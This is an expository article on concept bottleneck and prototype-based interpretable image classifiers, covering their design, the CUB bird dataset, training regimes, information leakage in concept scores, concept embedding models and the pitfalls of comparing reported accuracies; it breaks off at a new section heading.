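# Concept-bottleneck and prototype-based interpretable models, and how fairly they can be compared

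## What these models are and what they promise

Concept bottleneck models and prototype models are neural networks that classify images or texts through a layer people can read. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), that layer holds scores for named concepts, such as "curved beak" or "red wing". In a prototype model, it holds scores for how similar the input is to stored examples, usually patches of training images. Researchers propose both for fields such as medicine, where a person may want to check a model's decision before acting on it.

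An ordinary image classifier might be given a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker and have to choose its species from a list of 200. It turns the pixels into a long list of unnamed numbers, uses them to compute a score for each species, and picks the species with the highest score. A user who doubts the answer can inspect only the scores.

A CBM first uses the photograph to compute scores for a fixed list of bird attributes, such as wing colour, back pattern and beak shape. A second, much smaller part of the model then computes the species from those scores alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used 112 attributes and a single linear layer for the second part, so each species score is a weighted sum of the attribute scores.

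A prototype model compares parts of a new photograph with stored parts of training photographs. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) demonstrated their model, ProtoPNet, on a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The bird's head matched a stored patch of another red-bellied woodpecker's head with a similarity of 6.499, and its wing matched a stored wing patch with a similarity of 4.392. ProtoPNet multiplies each similarity by a weight, adds up the products for each species, and predicts the species with the largest total.

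### The shared template

Both designs have the same three parts. A backbone b turns the image x into features, an interpretable layer s turns the features into numbers with a stated meaning, and a prediction head h turns those numbers into class scores:

ŷ = h(s(b(x)))

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues write concept bottlenecks in this form. In *This Looks Better than That* (2024), Willard, Mokel and colleagues split prototype models into the same three modules and report that all ProtoPNet extensions existing at the time fit the scheme.

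The backbone is by far the largest part of the model. It is usually a network that others have already trained on a large, general collection of photographs, most often ImageNet, and that the model's builders either train further or leave frozen. Common choices are ResNet, VGG, DenseNet and Inception, often followed by the number of layers, as in ResNet-50.

Many backbones output a feature map, which is a coarse grid laid over the image with a list of numbers in every cell. In ProtoPNet, a bird photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding 128, 256 or 512 numbers. A prototype is a vector of the same length as one cell. The model compares it with all 49 cells, which gives a map of similarities, and keeps the highest value. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) describes the same steps, from feature map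 to similarity map to class, in three prominent designs. Enlarging the similarity map to the size of the photograph gives a heat map of where the prototype matches. The heat map is only a rough guide, because in a standard backbone such as ResNet-50 the numbers in one cell can depend on most or all of the image.

The prediction head is small by design. It is usually a linear layer, because anyone can then look up how much a given concept or prototype counts towards a given class. For grading knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues instead used a small three-layer network, which is harder to read than a table of weights. ProtoTree, a later prototype model, uses a decision tree.

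Much of the evidence on these models also depends on linear probes. A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on frozen features, with no interpretable layer in between. Its accuracy shows how well a weighted sum of those features predicts the labels. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) uses the probe as the reference for a concept model on the same backbone, so the gap between the two measures the accuracy lost by adding the concept layer. Researchers can also train probes to predict concepts instead of classes. When Koh and colleagues trained probes to recover bird attributes from an ordinary classifier, the average error was 0.09, compared with 0.03 for models that had learned the attributes directly.

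A vision-language model (VLM) such as CLIP offers a way to get concept scores without labelled concepts. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and its training places matching images and texts close together in a single vector space. To score a photograph for "curved beak", one encodes the photograph and the phrase and takes the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Tapli and colleagues then standardise the result:

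c = (E_text(concept) · E_image(x) − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores over the training images. The result measures how well a phrase fits an image compared with a typical training image. This is weaker than a judgement that the beak is curved, but it requires no annotation, and many concept models now rely on it.

### Three promises

The first promise is that a person can follow the model's reasoning. With a CBM, one can change a concept score and see how the prediction changes. This supports explanations like Koh and colleagues' example for knee x-rays, that the model would not have predicted severe arthritis if it had not scored the joint space as too narrow. For prototype models, *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of the field, lists three reasons people call ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the final layer is a simple linear model, the decision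 rests on the prototypes alone, and the prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the first two, but only experiments can show whether the prototypes are meaningful.

The second promise is that a person can correct the model. In a CBM, the user can intervene by replacing a wrong concept score at test time, and the head then recomputes the label. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact can correct that score, and the predicted grade changes accordingly. Koh and colleagues simulated this by feeding in the true concept values from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the typical error (root mean squared error, on a scale from 0 to 3) from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologists took part, so the experiment measured how much correct values improve the predictions, but not how often people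 would supply them.

Correcting a prototype model typically means changing the model itself rather than a single prediction. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) aims to make such edits possible in real time. The method starts from one trained ProtoPNet and computes a set of alternative models that perform about as well. The user can then search this set for a model with more acceptable prototypes.

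The third promise is that interpretability reduces accuracy only a little. The most accurate bottleneck model of Koh and colleagues misclassified 19.9% of the test birds, against 17.5% for the corresponding network without concept training. On the x-rays, the bottleneck model had a slightly lower error than its counterpart, 0.418 against 0.441. Chen and colleagues tried six backbones and lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy by switching to ProtoPNet, which was more accurate than the original network on the two VGG backbones. These studies compared each interpretable model with its uninterpretable counterpart on the same images. Comparisons between rival interpretable models have often been much less closely matched.

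These promises set the models apart from post-hoc methods, which explain an ordinary network after training without changing it. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, objected that one can easily produce several conflicting but convincing explanations of the same prediction, none of them the real reason for it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) likewise traces the interest in built-in interpretability to doubts about the robustness and fidelity of post-hoc methods. Koh and colleagues add that even if a probe finds "narrow joint space" somewhere inside an ordinary network, it is unclear how to change only that concept and see whether the diagnosis changes in response.

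The template guarantees that the label follows from the numbers in the interpretable layer, but not how those numbers arise. A "curved beak" score might respond to the bird's general appearance and hardly at all to its beak, which is a failure of grounding, or it might carry information about the species beyond the beak's shape, which is leakage. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) therefore make the benefits of concept models conditional on concepts that respond to the right visual evidence and hide no additional information about the task. High accuracy on labels and concepts does not establish either condition.

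### The bird dataset

Most of the comparisons use one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB). Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) collected 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species through Flickr searches and had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers filter and annotate them. The usual split, as TensorFlow lists it, has 5,994 training and 5,794 test images, or roughly 30 of each per species.

Every photograph has a bounding box around the bird and keypoints for 15 body parts, such as the beak or the tail. Each keypoint gives the part's location, which is the median of five workers' clicks, and whether the part is visible. There are also 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. Most attributes describe the colour, pattern or shape of a particular part, so researchers can use the keypoints to check whether a concept score responds to the right place.

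Concept models rarely use the 312 attributes unchanged. Each image was labelled by a single non-expert crowdworker, and the labels contain many errors. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crow images are labelled as having black wings, every crow image gets that label. They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species after the vote, which left 112 concepts. Later work has largely adopted this version.

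The vote gives all images of a species the same concept vector, even when males and females have different plumage or a branch hides a bird's legs. Saralajew and colleagues point out that a model that recognises the species can therefore fill in all 112 concepts correctly from a lookup table, without evidence for any of them in the image. Prototype models avoid this problem because they normally train on species labels alone. The two families therefore learn from different information on the same photographs, which complicates any direct comparison of their accuracy.

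### Where the designs came from

Wah and colleagues offered CUB partly as a testbed for attribute-based recognition, the approach from which the CBM developed. In 2009 Kumar and colleagues had used describable attributes to recognise faces, and Lampert and colleagues had used them to identify animals, including kinds absent from the training images. End-to-end neural networks soon became more accurate than such systems, and Koh and colleagues trace the belief in a trade-off between concepts and accuracy to that episode.

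The prototype line of work began with a network that Li and colleagues presented in 2018. It compresses a whole image into a short code, measures the distance from that code to a set of learned prototype codes, and classifies the image by a weighted sum of the distances. A decoder turns each prototype back into a picture that people can look at. With 15 prototypes, the network reached 99.22% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, against 99.23% for a plain convolutional network. But the decoder failed to produce realistic pictures for natural photographs. ProtoPNet dropped the decoder and tied each prototype to a patch of a real training image.

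*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) starts from linear regression and lets the weights vary with the input. The prediction becomes Σ θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x), where hᵢ(x) is the strength of concept i and θᵢ(x) is its weight for that input. A penalty in training keeps the weights from changing abruptly between similar inputs. The network learns its own concepts, and people interpret each one by looking at the examples that activate it most. The 2020 concept-bottleneck model instead fixes the concepts in advance and trains a layer to match them.

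### What a fair comparison holds constant

Papers that introduce a new design usually include a table in which it beats earlier ones. The models in the table should share a backbone, because a better backbone can raise accuracy by itself. Tapli and colleagues trained linear probes, with no concept layer, on ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. Accuracy was 91.30% with a ResNet and 96.56% with the newer Perception Encoder, a gain of more than five points. Published concept models use different backbones. According to *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), one family used Inception, another model ResNet-18 and a third ResNet-34. The same objection applies to a comparison by Tapli and colleagues on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They report 92.50% with the Perception Encoder next to 65.13% for an older concept model, a number they took from its original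 paper.

Two backbones of the same type can still differ in their pretraining data. Willard and colleagues used backbones pretrained on ImageNet, except for ResNet-50, which was pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plant and animal species. Their best ResNet-50 model reached 87.0% on CUB and their best ResNet-34 model 75.3%, but these two results alone don't show how much of the difference comes from the larger network and how much from the more relevant pretraining. Caltech also warns on CUB's official page that CUB shares images with ImageNet, so a backbone pretrained on ImageNet may already have been trained on some of the test images.

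Cropping matters about as much. Chen and colleagues cropped the photographs to the bounding box for their main results. With the VGG-19 backbone, ProtoPNet scored 78.0% on these crops and 72.7% on full photographs. This 5.3-point drop is larger than any gap they found between ProtoPNet and its uninterpretable counterparts.

The tuning budget is harder to see in a results table. These models have many settings, such as learning rates and the weights of the training objectives, and a team tends to search harder for good settings for its own method than for its competitors'. Willard and colleagues gave each variant the same 12 GPU-days of automatic search. With this tuning and a different similarity measure, the original ProtoPNet reached 87.0%, then the best result for a prototype model on uncropped CUB images. Training length is also part of the tuning budget. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck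 Models* reports 100 passes over the data for a model that its original developers had trained for 1,000.

Even that 87.0% depends on which checkpoint, or trained version of the model, is reported. CUB has no official validation set, and some papers report the checkpoint that does best on the test images. Willard and colleagues got 87.0% that way. When they set aside a tenth of the training images and chose the checkpoint by accuracy on those, they got 86.4%, the same as the published score of Deformable ProtoPNet, an earlier competitor.

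Compared models should also have interpretable layers of the same size, or at least have the sizes reported beside their accuracy. ProtoPNet stores ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 for CUB, while one of Willard and colleagues' models reached 86.2% accuracy with 253. A larger layer gives the head more inputs and makes the explanation longer to read. Alshami and colleagues observe that evaluations of concept models often ignore the number of concepts, but a model that gains a point of accuracy by adding many concepts may have become less interpretable.

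## Concept bottlenecks trained on labelled concepts

The models in this section learn from images in which people have labelled the class and each concept. In 2020, Koh and colleagues described three ways to train such a model. The choice of method affects the model's accuracy. It also affects what information the concept scores contain, and therefore whether a person can rely on them.

### Three training regimes

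In the shared template's notation, the backbone b and the interpretable layer s together form the concept predictor, g(x) = s(b(x)), which turns an image x into k concept scores. The prediction head h is the label predictor, so the full model is ŷ = h(g(x)). To build this model, Koh and colleagues resize one layer of an ordinary network to k units and add a loss that trains each unit to predict the label of one concept.

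Training therefore uses two losses. The concept loss L_C measures how far the k scores are from the concept labels c, and the label loss L_Y measures how far the prediction is from the true class y. All sums below run over the training images.

Independent training fits the two parts separately:

g = argmin Σ L_C(g(x), c)

h = argmin Σ L_Y(h(c), y)

The head learns from the true concept values, although at test time it receives predicted ones.

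Sequential training fits g in the same way, but then trains the head on the outputs of g:

h = argmin Σ L_Y(h(g(x)), y)

This lets the head adapt to the mistakes that the concept predictor usually makes.

Joint training fits both parts at once:

g, h = argmin Σ [L_Y(h(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)]

The number λ sets how much concept errors count. As λ approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary classifier, and as λ grows very large, it approaches the sequential model. In between, training can move the concept scores away from the concept labels wherever this improves the class prediction.

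For a yes-or-no concept, the network first computes a logit ℓ, which can be any real number, then converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^−ℓ). In the sequential and joint bird models, Koh and colleagues passed the logits to the head instead of the probabilities, which later turned out to affect interventions.

### Accuracy on birds and knee x-rays

The x-ray data contained 36,369 knee images from 4,172 patients. For the concept predictor, Koh and colleagues used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and retrained its last 12 convolutional layers. For the birds, they retrained all of an Inception-v3, also pretrained on ImageNet. They used validation images to choose the λ with the best label accuracy among models that still predicted concepts well, which was 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds.

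| Model | X-ray grade error | X-ray concept error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |
| Ordinary network with added concept loss | 0.425 | not reported | 16.2% | not reported |

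The x-ray errors are root mean squared errors. Later backbones have made the absolute figures obsolete, but the models for each task share a backbone, so the differences between rows are still informative.

On the bird data, the independent and sequential models scored more than six points below the ordinary network, and the joint model scored 2.4 points below it. The network in the last row is arguably the fairer reference, because it also learned from the concept labels, through an extra loss, but did not have to pass its prediction through the concepts. The joint model scored 3.7 points below that network.

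Only about one concept label in ten is positive on birds, so the low concept errors should be compared with the error of about 10% that a model would get by always predicting "no". The F1 score ignores correct "no" predictions and separates the models more clearly, with 0.92 for the bottleneck models and 0.77 for the probe.

Koh and colleagues also tested whether concepts protect a model from misleading backgrounds. They cut out the birds and pasted them onto new scenes, giving each species one type of background in training and a different one at test time. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test images and the joint model 48.2%. Many species share each concept, so a concept appears against many backgrounds in training and is harder to confuse with any one of them.

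### What an intervention does

As an example with invented weights, suppose a model uses three concepts to tell two woodpecker species apart. In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, a shadow falls across the bird's back. The model gives "barred back" a score of 0.2, although the back is barred.

| | Red crown | Barred back | White wing patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for red-bellied woodpecker | 1 | 3 | −2 |
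| Weight for red-headed woodpecker | 2 | −2 | 3 |
| Predicted score | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Score after the intervention | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 |

Each species' logit is the weighted sum of the three scores. Before the intervention:

red-bellied: 1(0.9) + 3(0.2) − 2(0.3) = 0.9

red-headed: 2(0.9) − 2(0.2) + 3(0.3) = 2.3

The model picks the wrong species, with a probability of 80%. A user then sets "barred back" to 1:

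red-bellied: 1(0.9) + 3(1) − 2(0.3) = 3.3

red-headed: 2(0.9) − 2(1) + 3(0.3) = 0.7

The model now picks the right species, with a probability of 93%. The correction works because the head treats a score of 1 as "present". A head that had learned to extract other information from the score's exact value might respond differently.

For the x-rays, Koh and colleagues corrected concepts in a fixed order, starting with the one whose correction had helped most on validation images. This partly explains why just two corrections reduced the error so much. The independent model was slightly worse than the other two with no corrections but the best with all ten concepts corrected, since its head was trained on true concept values. In a joint model with λ = 0.01, which put little weight on the concepts, replacing the predicted values with the true ones slightly increased the error.

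Interventions were more awkward on the bird dataset. A head that takes logits has no obvious input for "certainly present", because a probability of 1 corresponds to an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training logits for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They corrected whole groups of concepts at a time, such as all wing colours, in random order, and had to correct several groups to get a large gain. A joint model that passed probabilities to the head responded better to corrections, but its error without corrections was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% with logits.

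These simulations are optimistic, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge. The corrections on birds came from species-level labels, so the simulations assume that experts never misjudge a concept and that all birds of a species look alike.

### How a score can carry the label

Soft scores can carry information that the concept's name does not cover. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, illustrate this with a classifier for cats and dogs whose only concepts are "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the concepts cannot distinguish them. But if the concept predictor gives cats 0.92 for fur and 0.88 for tail, and dogs the reverse (these numbers are invented), a head that compares the two scores can classify every animal correctly while each concept prediction remains accurate. If a user corrects both scores to 1, the difference disappears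 and the head can only guess.

Joint training rewards such a code because it lowers the label loss and barely raises the concept loss. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested this on the knee x-rays by training models with a single concept. A head given the true value of that concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. For the concept with the largest gap, the error was 0.80 with the true value and 0.44 with the jointly trained score. The score for a single concept therefore held most of the information the model needed to predict the grade, beyond what the concept itself provided.

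The sequential and independent models stayed much closer to the head with true values, which suggested that separate training prevents leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that sequential training is not enough to prevent it. They took handwritten digits, removed all fours and fives, and trained a concept predictor for "is a four" and "is a five", so every concept label was "no". A head trained to tell odd from even digits using the two soft scores should have reached 50% accuracy, but it reached 69%.

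The concept predictor had never received the odd-even labels. Mahinpei and colleagues explain the result geometrically. A concept probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so it also contains information about where the image lies relative to the others. The "four" score correlated at −0.72 with the direction along which the digit images vary most, and position along that direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

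Another experiment replaced meaningful concepts with random ones, each defined by which side of a random plane an image falls on. With 100 of these, the soft scores predicted odd or even with 92% accuracy, against 99% for a network using the pixels. High label accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a set of concepts is relevant to the task. Accuracy can also depend on small design choices. On an artificial dataset, it fell from 95.9% to 89.5% when the concept outputs were put through a sigmoid. Both figures are higher than the 74.5% that the true concept labels supported.

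Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps to check which parts of the image the bird concepts depended on. In both the independent and the joint model, the "wing pattern" scores responded to the entire bird, and the "leg colour" scores did not respond to the leg. They caution that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept models, so this evidence is weaker than the one-concept test.

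### Hard concepts and autoregressive prediction

The obvious remedy is to pass only zeros and ones to the head. In the cat and dog example, 0.92 and 0.88 both become 1, which removes the code. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) confirmed this on artificial data whose concepts were designed to be useless. Accuracy was high with soft scores but near 0.5, the level of guessing, with hard ones. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test with shuffled concept labels. A hard model stayed at or near chance, while a model built without concept annotations was almost as accurate as with the correct labels.

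But hard models tend to be less accurate. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) attributes this to independent training, which prevents the concept predictor and the head from adapting to each other. Havasi and colleagues identify two more specific causes: the concept list may lack information needed to predict the label, or the concept predictor may handle related concepts badly.

The second cause arises because a standard predictor treats each concept separately. Suppose it gives "fur" and "scales" a probability of 0.5 each for a blurred animal. If one draws hard values from these probabilities, a quarter of the draws have both fur and scales, and another quarter have neither. An autoregressive predictor decides the concepts one after another, and each decision takes the earlier ones into account:

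p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x, c₁) · … · p(c_k | x, c₁, …, c_k−1)

Once the concept predictor samples "fur" as present, it can give "scales" a probability near zero. Havasi and colleagues sample 200 concept vectors per image this way, run the label head on each and average the resulting label probabilities.

On CUB they counted how often a model got all 112 concepts right at once:

| Model | All concepts correct | Species correct | Training epochs | Head |
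|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% | 60 | linear |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% | 60 | linear |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% | 60 | linear |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% | 150 | two-layer |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% | 200 | two-layer |

The joint model with λ = 0.01 almost never predicted every concept correctly, but it predicted the species correctly in 82.1% of cases. The autoregressive model's accuracy came within one percentage point of the best soft model's. Unlike the joint and sequential models, it became more accurate as Havasi and colleagues corrected its concepts.

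The comparison between hard and soft models is not fair, though, because the hard models had a larger head and trained for more epochs (passes over the data). Leakage cannot explain the 20-point gap in concept accuracy between the hard model and the soft independent model, because both train their concept predictors with the same objective. The gap probably comes from longer training or some other difference in settings. On the second dataset, hospital records labelled with a patient-risk score, both models trained for 20 epochs and had the same concept accuracy, 38.7%.

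The autoregressive model's concept accuracy on CUB also needs qualifying, because all birds of a species have the same concept labels. The first few concepts predicted may already identify the species and so determine the rest. Getting all 112 right is then nearly the same as recognising the species, which is consistent with how close the two figures are, at 81.4% and 81.7%. On the hospital records, where concepts vary within each class, the autoregressive gain in concept accuracy was 2.3 points.

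The method is also slow to train. By Havasi and colleagues' approximate timings, the autoregressive bird model took about 4.6 hours and the soft models took less than one. On the hospital records, each epoch took seven times as long. Interventions are more complicated too. If a user corrects the tenth concept, the model has already sampled the first nine without using the correction, so it has to give more weight to the samples that made the corrected value likely.

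When the concept list is incomplete, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, a set of extra unnamed yes-or-no variables that the model learns for itself. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) argues that this sacrifices interpretability and the ability to intervene. Havasi and colleagues' own experiments support only the claim about interpretability. On the bird data, interventions were less effective for the first one or two groups of concepts, but then became as effective as interventions on a model trained on the complete list.

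### Measuring leakage

Researchers also needed a way to say how much a model leaks. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, base theirs on mutual information, I(a; b), which measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. The uncertainty itself is the entropy, H(b). Their concepts-task leakage score compares what the predicted score ĉᵢ reveals about the label with what the true concept cᵢ reveals:

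CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Suppose a task's label is "yes" when at least one of two concepts is present, and each concept appears independently in half of the images. Knowing whether the first concept is present removes about 38% of the uncertainty about the label. Suppose also that a model scores the first concept 0.9 when it is present, 0.4 when only the second is present and 0.1 when neither is. A threshold of 0.5 then always classifies the first concept correctly, but the score also completely determines the label, so the leakage score is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62.

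A second measure, interconcept leakage, applies the same idea to pairs of concepts. It asks whether two predicted scores reveal more about each other than the true concepts do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Leakage can go undetected in accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft models on computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both predicted all concepts and labels perfectly. When the researchers replaced every concept score with its true value, the first model still matched a head trained on true concepts, but the second fell 67 percentage points short of it. The correlation between the concepts-task score and this kind of shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight datasets and was 0.72 on CUB.

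They found four main causes of leakage:

- A low λ puts too little weight on the concept labels. Raising it helps up to a point, but leakage never fell to zero in the soft models and sometimes rose again at very high values.
- Logits leave more room for extra information than probabilities do, and vectors leave more still, which affects concept embedding models.
- With part of the concept list removed, leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons.
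- A linear head on a task that is not linear in the concepts increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons.

The last result is inconvenient because people choose linear heads for their readability. If a linear head cannot fully express the relation between the concepts and the label, joint training can encode the rest of that relation in the concept scores, where people cannot read it.

Whether hard models leak depends partly on the definition. Parisini and colleagues treat them as free of leakage by construction, and *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the target y that the soft scores add to the hard ones, I(y; ĉ | c). But in Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with 100 random concepts, even the hard values predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 78% accuracy. Neither definition counts this as leakage,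 because the information is in the concept labels themselves, yet the accuracy is just as misleading to a user who takes it as a sign that the concepts are relevant.

### When the concept list is incomplete

Most of this work treats leakage as a fault to remove. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that removing it is often impractical, because real concept lists rarely contain everything the label depends on. When the list is incomplete, the image X contains information about the label Y that the concepts C do not (I(Y; X | C) > 0). A model without leakage cannot use that information, however well it is trained.

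Mahinpei and colleagues had already demonstrated the effect. Their label depended on three independent concepts, but they gave a joint model only two. The model still predicted the label with an AUC of 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a network given the true values of the two concepts reached 0.875. The joint model's two concept scores contained information about the third concept, and either score predicted it with an AUC of about 0.75.

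Espinosa Zarlenga does not defend that kind of mixing. The proposal is to allow "benign leakage", in which each concept representation splits into a part that an intervention changes and a residual R that it leaves alone. The residual should hold what the concepts lack, I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), and the information about each concept should stay in the part that a user can edit. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures the label error after replacing all concept scores with their true values:

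L_int = Σ L_Y(h(g(x | C := c)), y)

The residual stays in place during the replacement, so the head learns to use correct concept values where they are available and the residual for the rest.

The main test used CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts. An independent model reached 47.6% accuracy. A model with 500 additional unnamed units, trained with the new loss, reached 73.3%, predicted the concepts about equally well and improved with interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as between two independent models that differed only in their random starting point. Without the new loss, an average of 2.0 matched.

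This is good evidence that a model can leak and still respond sensibly to corrections, but weaker evidence that it is interpretable. Matching the five largest weights does not show how much the 500 unnamed units contribute together, and the 26-point gain in accuracy must come largely from them. Parisini and colleagues also found that interventions are a poor test for models trained with them, since concept embedding models can leak heavily and still do well. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial, but argues that any explanation from an incomplete list of concepts is partial, and that a non-leaky model is much less accurate without offering a better explanation.

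Parisini and colleagues give the example of a cancer model that recommends treatment from concepts describing a local tissue sample, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If that information enters through the tumour-grade score, a clinician who corrects the grade may also erase the evidence of spread. Putting the evidence in a separate residual would avoid this error, but the clinician would still not know that the recommendation depended on it. Parisini and colleagues advise developers to train several heads on the true concepts first. If none is accurate enough and no further concepts are available, they conclude that the task does not suit a concept-based model. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes an intermediate position. It argues that extra information about the label can be useful if the model controls it well, but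 that information about one concept in another's score is always undesirable.

The bird experiment may also overstate how much the missing concepts matter. Parisini and colleagues also used a 22-concept version of CUB, and a head given the concepts' true values identified 83.6% of the birds. If the two versions are comparable, the 22 concepts contain far more information about the species than the independent model's 47.6% accuracy suggests. Much of that model's shortfall would then come from wrongly predicted concepts or from its simpler, linear head, and developers could address both without adding unnamed units.

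## Concepts represented as vectors or distributions

When a model passes only one number per concept to the head, any information missing from the concept list can reach the head only through those numbers. Several later designs give each concept a richer representation. The best known is the concept embedding model (CEM). Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues proposed it in *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) for tasks with incomplete concept lists. CEM represents each concept with vectors and shows the user one score per concept, computed from those vectors.

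### An "on" vector and an "off" vector

A CEM processes an image x in four steps:

1. The backbone turns x into a list of features.
2. For each concept i, two small layers turn these features into two vectors of m numbers. The "on" vector ĉᵢ⁺ stands for the concept being present, and the "off" vector ĉᵢ⁻ for its being absent.
3. A scoring layer, shared by all concepts, takes both vectors and computes the probability p̂ᵢ that the concept is present. This is the concept score the user sees.
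4. The model mixes the two vectors according to that probability, joins the mixed vectors of all concepts end to end and passes the result to a linear head.

The mixing formula is:

ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ ĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ) ĉᵢ⁻

In an example with invented numbers, m = 2 and the "curved beak" vectors for one photograph are (4, 1) for "on" and (−2, 3) for "off". If the model gives the concept a probability of 0.1, the head receives 0.1(4, 1) + 0.9(−2, 3) = (−1.4, 2.8). If a user sees that the beak is curved and sets the probability to 1, the head receives (4, 1) instead.

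A CEM trains jointly, with random corrections. Each time the model processes a training image, each concept's predicted probability has a 25% chance of being replaced by the true value, 0 or 1. The head therefore trains on the unmixed vectors that an intervention produces. When a concept has been corrected, the label loss adjusts only the vector that matches the true value, which ties each vector more closely to its meaning. CEMs trained this way responded much better to interventions than those trained without corrections, but were slightly less accurate. The benefit levelled off at a correction rate of about 25%.

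### What the vectors gained

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared CEM with CBMs that use hard or soft concept scores, with an ordinary network, and with a CBM that has extra unnamed units beside its concept scores. They gave this last model a concept layer the same size as CEM's. The table shows label accuracy.

| Task | Hard scores | Soft scores | Scores plus unnamed units | CEM | Ordinary network |
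|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot (incomplete concepts) | 48.0% | 48.2% | 96.7% | 97.1% | 97.6% |
| CelebA (incomplete concepts) | 24.2% | 25.1% | 30.2% | 30.6% | 26.8% |
| XOR (complete concepts) | 51.3% | 51.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| CUB (complete concepts) | 67.1% | 73.0% | 70.7% | 77.1% | 73.4% |

In the artificial Dot task, the label is whether two arrows point in roughly the same direction, while each concept compares one arrow with a fixed reference. In CelebA, a dataset of photographs of celebrities' faces, eight yes-or-no attributes define 256 classes. The models learned only six of these attributes as concepts, so four classes remain possible even when all six are right. In XOR, the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The concepts determine the label, but a linear head cannot compute it from the two concept scores.

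These figures are dated, since researchers have rebuilt models of this family on newer backbones, but they still show where the gain came from. On both incomplete tasks, the model with unnamed units did about as well as CEM, so the extra capacity explains most of the improvement over single scores. In a further test on CUB with only 28 of the 112 concepts, CEM reached 76.8% accuracy, almost the same as with the full list, and the model with unnamed units reached 77.2%. This also suggests that much of CEM's accuracy did not depend on which concepts had names.

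Representing concepts as vectors made more difference to interventions. Correcting concepts steadily improved CEM but barely helped the model with unnamed units. On CelebA, CEM also gained far more than models that represent each concept with a single score. On CUB, where the concept list is complete, most single-score models gained more from correct interventions than CEM did.

CEM was also more robust when the simulated user made a few wrong corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that even the wrong vector carries information about the label. This protects against user mistakes, but it also means the user's correction does not fully control what information about the image reaches the head.

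### A distribution for each concept

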